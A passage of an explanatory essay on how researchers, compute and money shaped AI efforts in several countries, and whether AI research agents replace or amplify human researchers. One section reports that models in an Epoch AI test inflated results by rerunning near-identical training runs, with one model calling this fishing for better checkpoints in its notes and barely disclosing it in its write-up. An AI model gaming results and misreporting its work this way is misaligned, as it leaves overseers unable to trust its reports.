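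By August 2026 the mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models) and approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The compute came to 9.3 million chip-hours, equal to about 1,060 chips running for a year, or four or five per project. That would significantly help a university group, but the world's largest AI data centre in June 2025 could have supplied all of it in about 31 hours, if the Indian chips were as fast as H100s. The total may leave out larger allocations to the companies building foundation models.

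One of those companies, Sarvam, adapted its earlier model, Sarvam M, from a French model by Mistral. Sarvam M scored 8 on the Intelligence Index. Sarvam then used the mission's chips to train Sarvam 105B from scratch, and that model scored 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). This suggests that Indian engineers had been short of compute, though methods everywhere also improved between the two models.

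Sarvam got more chips but still trailed its competitors. Open models of similar total size scored between 22 and 33, and on a hard test of command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5% while a Chinese rival scored 20.5%. The best of these open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, uses about half as many parameters per token as Sarvam 105B, so size does not explain the gap. Sarvam may have been held back by having less experience with large training runs.

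Sarvam's founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, took their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich, but they had returned to India years before the mission began. The Carnegie figures cannot show whether the mission has persuaded other researchers to return or stay, because most of the 2025 authors had chosen their jobs before its chips were available.

Sarvam has attracted private money since receiving public compute. Its latest funding round was worth $300 million and valued the company at $1.5 billion, and the government was due to receive a 1% to 2% stake in return for the chips, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam has since announced a service for running other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame this on a policy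 of backing chosen companies without building the industry around them. The service could still improve India's ability to use AI, which may matter more to most Indians than a better domestic model.

### Canada kept the professors

Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the American military's role in funding AI. Yoshua Bengio built his career in Montreal. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave a group that included both men a few hundred thousand dollars a year, when few other funders took neural networks seriously. Hinton's group produced AlexNet in 2012. In 2017 Canada became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, with C$125 million, much of it to attract and keep leading academics.

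Canada lost AI students even though it kept their professors. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, went to Google and then co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. A famous supervisor attracts good students to a country, but those students also get the best foreign offers.

Early AI research needed talent and very little else, which suited Canada. Once researchers began to train much larger models, the advantage went to companies that already had data centres and profits to spend. In September 2025, investors valued Cohere, Canada's best-known language-model developer, at about $7 billion and OpenAI at around $500 billion. The Canadian government committed C$2 billion to AI compute in its 2024 budget, an amount that Anthropic spent on compute about every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

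It is hard to say whether Canada lacked compute or the capital to buy it, but money was probably the bigger constraint, because Canadian companies could legally order the same chips as American ones. Founders also moved to California for customers and experienced colleagues, which a grant for chips would not have supplied.

### France's researchers learned at American laboratories

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google DeepMind also employed researchers there. Three of these researchers founded Mistral in April 2023: Arthur Mensch from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. Lample and Lacroix had just helped create Meta's first Llama model and had learned to train large models on an American company's chips without having to leave France.

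Investors gave Mistral €105 million within weeks, before it had a product, so they were paying for the founders' skills. That September Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters that beat a Llama model almost twice its size. This is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that good methods matter most for small models.

Larger models took much more money. In 2025 Mistral raised another €1.7 billion and announced a French data centre with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26 on a newer and harder version of the Intelligence Index, while its Medium 3.5 scored only 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). Large 4 did much better at office work than at science. Its score is not comparable with K2 Horizon's 47, because the tests changed between versions (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*).

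People who were already in Paris made Mistral possible, but without capital they could hardly have gone beyond small models. American laboratories also helped by giving French researchers a reason to stay in France.

### Comparing the cases

| Country | Researchers | Compute | Money | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Mostly from abroad | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents approved for G42 | $300 million pledged to Falcon alone | K2 Horizon: 47, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 |
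| India | Share of NeurIPS authors down 2 points since 2022 | 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours | About $1.2 billion over five years | Sarvam 105B: 18, against 22 to 33 for similar-sized rivals |
| Canada | Kept Hinton and Bengio, lost many students | C$2 billion public programme | Cohere worth about $7 billion in 2025 | Cohere's Command models |
| France | Founders trained at American laboratories in Paris | 18,000 Nvidia chips announced in 2025 | €1.7 billion raised by Mistral in 2025 | Mistral Large 4: 26 on a harder version of the index |
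| United States | 34% of NeurIPS authors | 75% of the world's AI compute | Nearly $10 billion spent on compute by Anthropic in one quarter | Claude, GPT and Gemini |

A country can build good models without first educating its own researchers, as the United Arab Emirates has done. Canada kept its most eminent researchers, but that was not enough to produce the largest companies.

Comparing five countries cannot show how much each input matters. The countries differ in researchers, chips, money, customers and the year they started, so several explanations fit every result. Having one input also makes it easier to get the others. Emirati money paid for both researchers and chips, and Mistral's researchers attracted the money that paid for its chips.

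These countries are also well known partly because their efforts produced results. A government that spent heavily on foreign researchers and got no useful model would be unlikely to appear in such a table, and this omission makes money look more effective than it is.

### Scientists leaving the United States

The United States depends heavily on foreign researchers. Only 13% of 2025 NeurIPS authors took their first degree there. If 89% of that group stayed, they make up about a third of the authors working in the country, and the rest took their first degree abroad. A fall in arrivals could therefore do more damage than an exodus of Americans.

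Since 2025 the American government has given scientists in many fields a reason to leave. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation ended about $1 billion of grants in 2025 and the National Institutes of Health cancelled more than $1.8 billion. Courts and Congress have prevented or reversed some of the cuts. By early 2026 more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related fields had lost or left federal jobs, but many presumably retired or found other work in the United States.

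Surveys of scientists' intentions can overstate how many will leave. In a 2025 poll by the journal Nature, three-quarters of the American respondents were considering a move abroad, including 803 of the 1,030 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. People who were thinking of leaving were probably more likely to answer, and those considering a move may not make one. In the 2005 survey of Russian scientists, far more people said they would consider working for a hostile state than ever seem to have done so.

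Evidence of actual moves is more limited. Physics graduates who finished American doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years, according to *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Some of them were probably foreign students going home. More than half of the American states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, but this count includes states that lost only one. Nobody can measure the national total, according to the report. Ina Ganguli, who studied the Soviet emigration, said in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the United States would lose a significant number of scientists, according to *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns* from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing.

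None of these counts separates AI researchers from other scientists, and AI researchers have less reason to leave. A marine biologist who loses a federal grant may find that the nearest equivalent job is in Finland. An AI professor in the same position can join an American company that pays more and has far more chips than any foreign university. Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract scientists, and the European Union is spending hundreds of millions, but that money covers every field and mostly cannot buy AI researchers comparable compute.

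In the Carnegie figures, many more AI researchers still work in the United States than were educated there. But the figures are too early to be conclusive, because they are based on papers submitted in May 2025, only a few months after the cuts began.

Visa costs affect arrivals more directly. In September 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, for workers outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. The fee is less than four months' salary for a junior research scientist paid $350,000 a year at a company, but more than a year and a half's salary for a postdoctoral researcher paid $65,000 a year at a university.

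The fee therefore makes it harder for universities to hire from abroad but would seldom stop a leading AI company from doing so. Companies could still suffer later, because universities train their future staff. In Gofman and Jin's study, the loss of AI professors affected students who graduated four to six years afterwards. If the same delay applies here, the damage from American universities losing or failing to hire teachers in 2025 would begin to appear around 2030.

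## AI systems that do research work

By the time American employers are affected by any loss of AI teachers, AI systems may be doing much of the work those teachers' students would have done. In every calculation so far of what a country loses through emigration, people have been the only source of research labour. Once AI can do some of the research, a country can also get labour by running more chips. That could make emigrants easy to replace, or it could make the few people who direct the AI more valuable than any researcher was before.

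### What Claude does at Anthropic

In October 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026)). Writing code is only part of research, since someone also has to decide which experiments to run.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

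IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models then rated AI's role on a scale from 0 to 5 proposed by Epoch AI. AI at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

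Claude models both gathered the evidence and gave the ratings, so the 26% could easily be too high or too low. But a constant bias could not explain the rise since February. The percentage also does not measure how much the work was worth, and the tasks that people still lead may be the ones that matter most.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether this AI labour speeds up progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and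 is 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and research compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

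Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. This is weak evidence, because METR (2026) had warned in May that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half of the credit. A company whose researchers can suddenly produce far more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model in which both inputs count:

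*progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

In this model, tripling the pace takes about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, and 4.2 times as much if it doubles. Anthropic could buy the extra chips, but a country that can't would gain less from the same AI labour.

### Research that AI still does badly

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, equal to eight chips running for about 16 days. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain but made training much slower, so Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

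Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, could not match the human method's published score even though they had probably seen the method in their training data, so knowing the idea was not enough to carry it out well.

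In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each one, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

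The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that the experimenters fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' starting ideas were also sensible and resembled what the human authors had tried at first. But the agents gave up on their best ideas after small, badly designed tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

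Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, the grades were so low that a slightly more lenient reviewer would probably also have rejected both papers.

Later tests used stronger models and found a similar weakness. METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six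 models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, helps explain the difference. It works well where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

### The argument that AI replaces researchers

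One view is that emigration will matter less as AI improves. The argument has four steps:

1. AI can do the work that researchers do, including deciding what to try.
2. Getting more of this labour takes chips and electricity, not more people.
3. A country with enough compute and good enough models can therefore replace what its emigrants would have done.
4. Its progress then depends mainly on compute and access to models, and much less on who leaves.

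The evidence that AI can do research work is strong for engineering and weaker for judgement, though judgement may be improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing one next step is easier than planning a whole project, but research consists largely of such choices. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI improves itself at a pace limited only by compute. In that future, a country could continue developing AI even if all its researchers left.

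Access to the models is the weakest step for most countries. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an American export-control order temporarily removed Fable 5 from public use in June 2026. Customers who can use Fable 5 still don't get all of its research ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI development, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they wanted to test it. Anthropic's own staff have internal models to work with. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A country that relies on buying research labour from American companies would get a weaker version of it, on terms the country does not control.

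### The argument that AI makes good researchers more valuable

The opposite view starts from what AI does badly:

1. AI carries out research well but is poor at choosing questions, judging evidence and abandoning a bad approach.
2. A person with good judgement can therefore direct far more work than before.
3. Few people have this judgement, and it takes years to develop.
4. A country therefore loses more when one of them leaves.

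The rejected papers are consistent with this, since the agents had reasonable ideas and enough resources but nobody to tell them to start again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. However, the study covers programming in general, and more work per instruction is not always better work. It also found that people in every major occupation could complete coding tasks, so directing routine software work is not a rare skill.

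Neither argument gives a government much reason to worry about losing researchers who only carry out other people's designs. The two arguments lead to different conclusions about losing those who choose what research to do.

### Adding labour or multiplying it

The difference between the arguments is easier to see in the production function. Suppose a country has 100 researchers and ten of them leave. AI could add the labour of 900 researchers regardless of who is there to direct it, or it could make each researcher ten times as productive but contribute nothing without them. As before, the table gives talent and compute equal weight, and it holds compute constant.

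| What AI does | Output lost if σ = 1 | Output lost if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Adds nine times the researchers' labour | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Makes each researcher ten times as productive | 5.1% | 1.0% |

If AI adds labour, losing the ten emigrants hardly matters. If AI multiplies what each person does and σ is 1, their departure reduces output by the same percentage as before, but that output is 3.2 times as large. If σ is 0.5, their departure matters much less, even when AI multiplies what each person does, because the country now has more ideas than it has the compute to test.

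The argument that researchers become more valuable therefore also depends on good judgement producing more useful results from the same compute, which seems likely. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments, and its research director chooses 100 that yield 30 useful results. If her successor gets only 20, the laboratory has lost a third of its output, and extra AI labour will not make up for the loss unless the AI can choose experiments as well as she did.

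### A country with open-weight models and few researchers

An imaginary country has 1,000 AI researchers, and 900 of them emigrate. It keeps its data centres and can download open-weight models, so no foreign company or government can switch off the models it has already downloaded.

A country that loses researchers should still be able to use AI. Agents can do much of the engineering needed to adapt a model for hospitals or tax offices, and 100 people can supervise a lot of that work. The models available to the country would be weaker than the best, but perhaps not by much. Import AI (2026) describes a set of games, in seven tiers of difficulty, that tests whether a model can discover things about an unfamiliar situation by itself. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed some tasks in the sixth tier, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight GLM-5.2 completed some in the fourth. Only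 Opus 5 and Fable 5 completed any in the seventh.

Developing new methods would be harder. If a country loses 900 of its 1,000 researchers and AI adds labour equal to 9,000, it has the equivalent of 9,100, only 9% less than a rival that has the same AI and kept all 1,000 of its researchers. If AI instead makes each researcher ten times as productive, the remaining 100 do as much as the original 1,000 did without AI, but only a tenth as much as the rival.

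The two arguments differ most if the last 100 researchers also leave. The country would still have the labour of 9,000 researchers if AI can replace people, and none if AI only multiplies their work. For research into new methods, today's evidence suggests the result would be much closer to none. An agent working alone on an open question has produced papers that experts rejected, and some models have exaggerated their results. A country with no experts would struggle to notice these problems. Keeping the last few dozen good researchers may therefore be worth far more than keeping the same number when there were 1,000.

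Those few dozen would also have more reason to leave. If the best models and plenty of chips make a researcher ten times as productive in San Francisco, while open-weight models and fewer chips make her three times as productive at home, the gap between what employers in the two places can afford to pay her becomes more than three times as wide. AI would then increase emigration among the researchers it had made hardest to replace.

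A shortage of chips could also limit the country, although it could still run small experiments. The average project in India's public programme received enough chip time for about 13 attempts at Epoch AI's test. But AI agents need chips to run as well as for their experiments, whereas human researchers need them only for experiments. A country short of chips, such as Russia, would have to divert some from experiments to run the agents that design those experiments.

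The country would also have to decide whether to train more researchers. If AI systems can judge research well within a few years, students starting a doctorate now may finish too late to be needed. If they can't, and the country has stopped training researchers, it would have nobody to replace the 100 who stayed, and its most experienced teachers would already be abroad.
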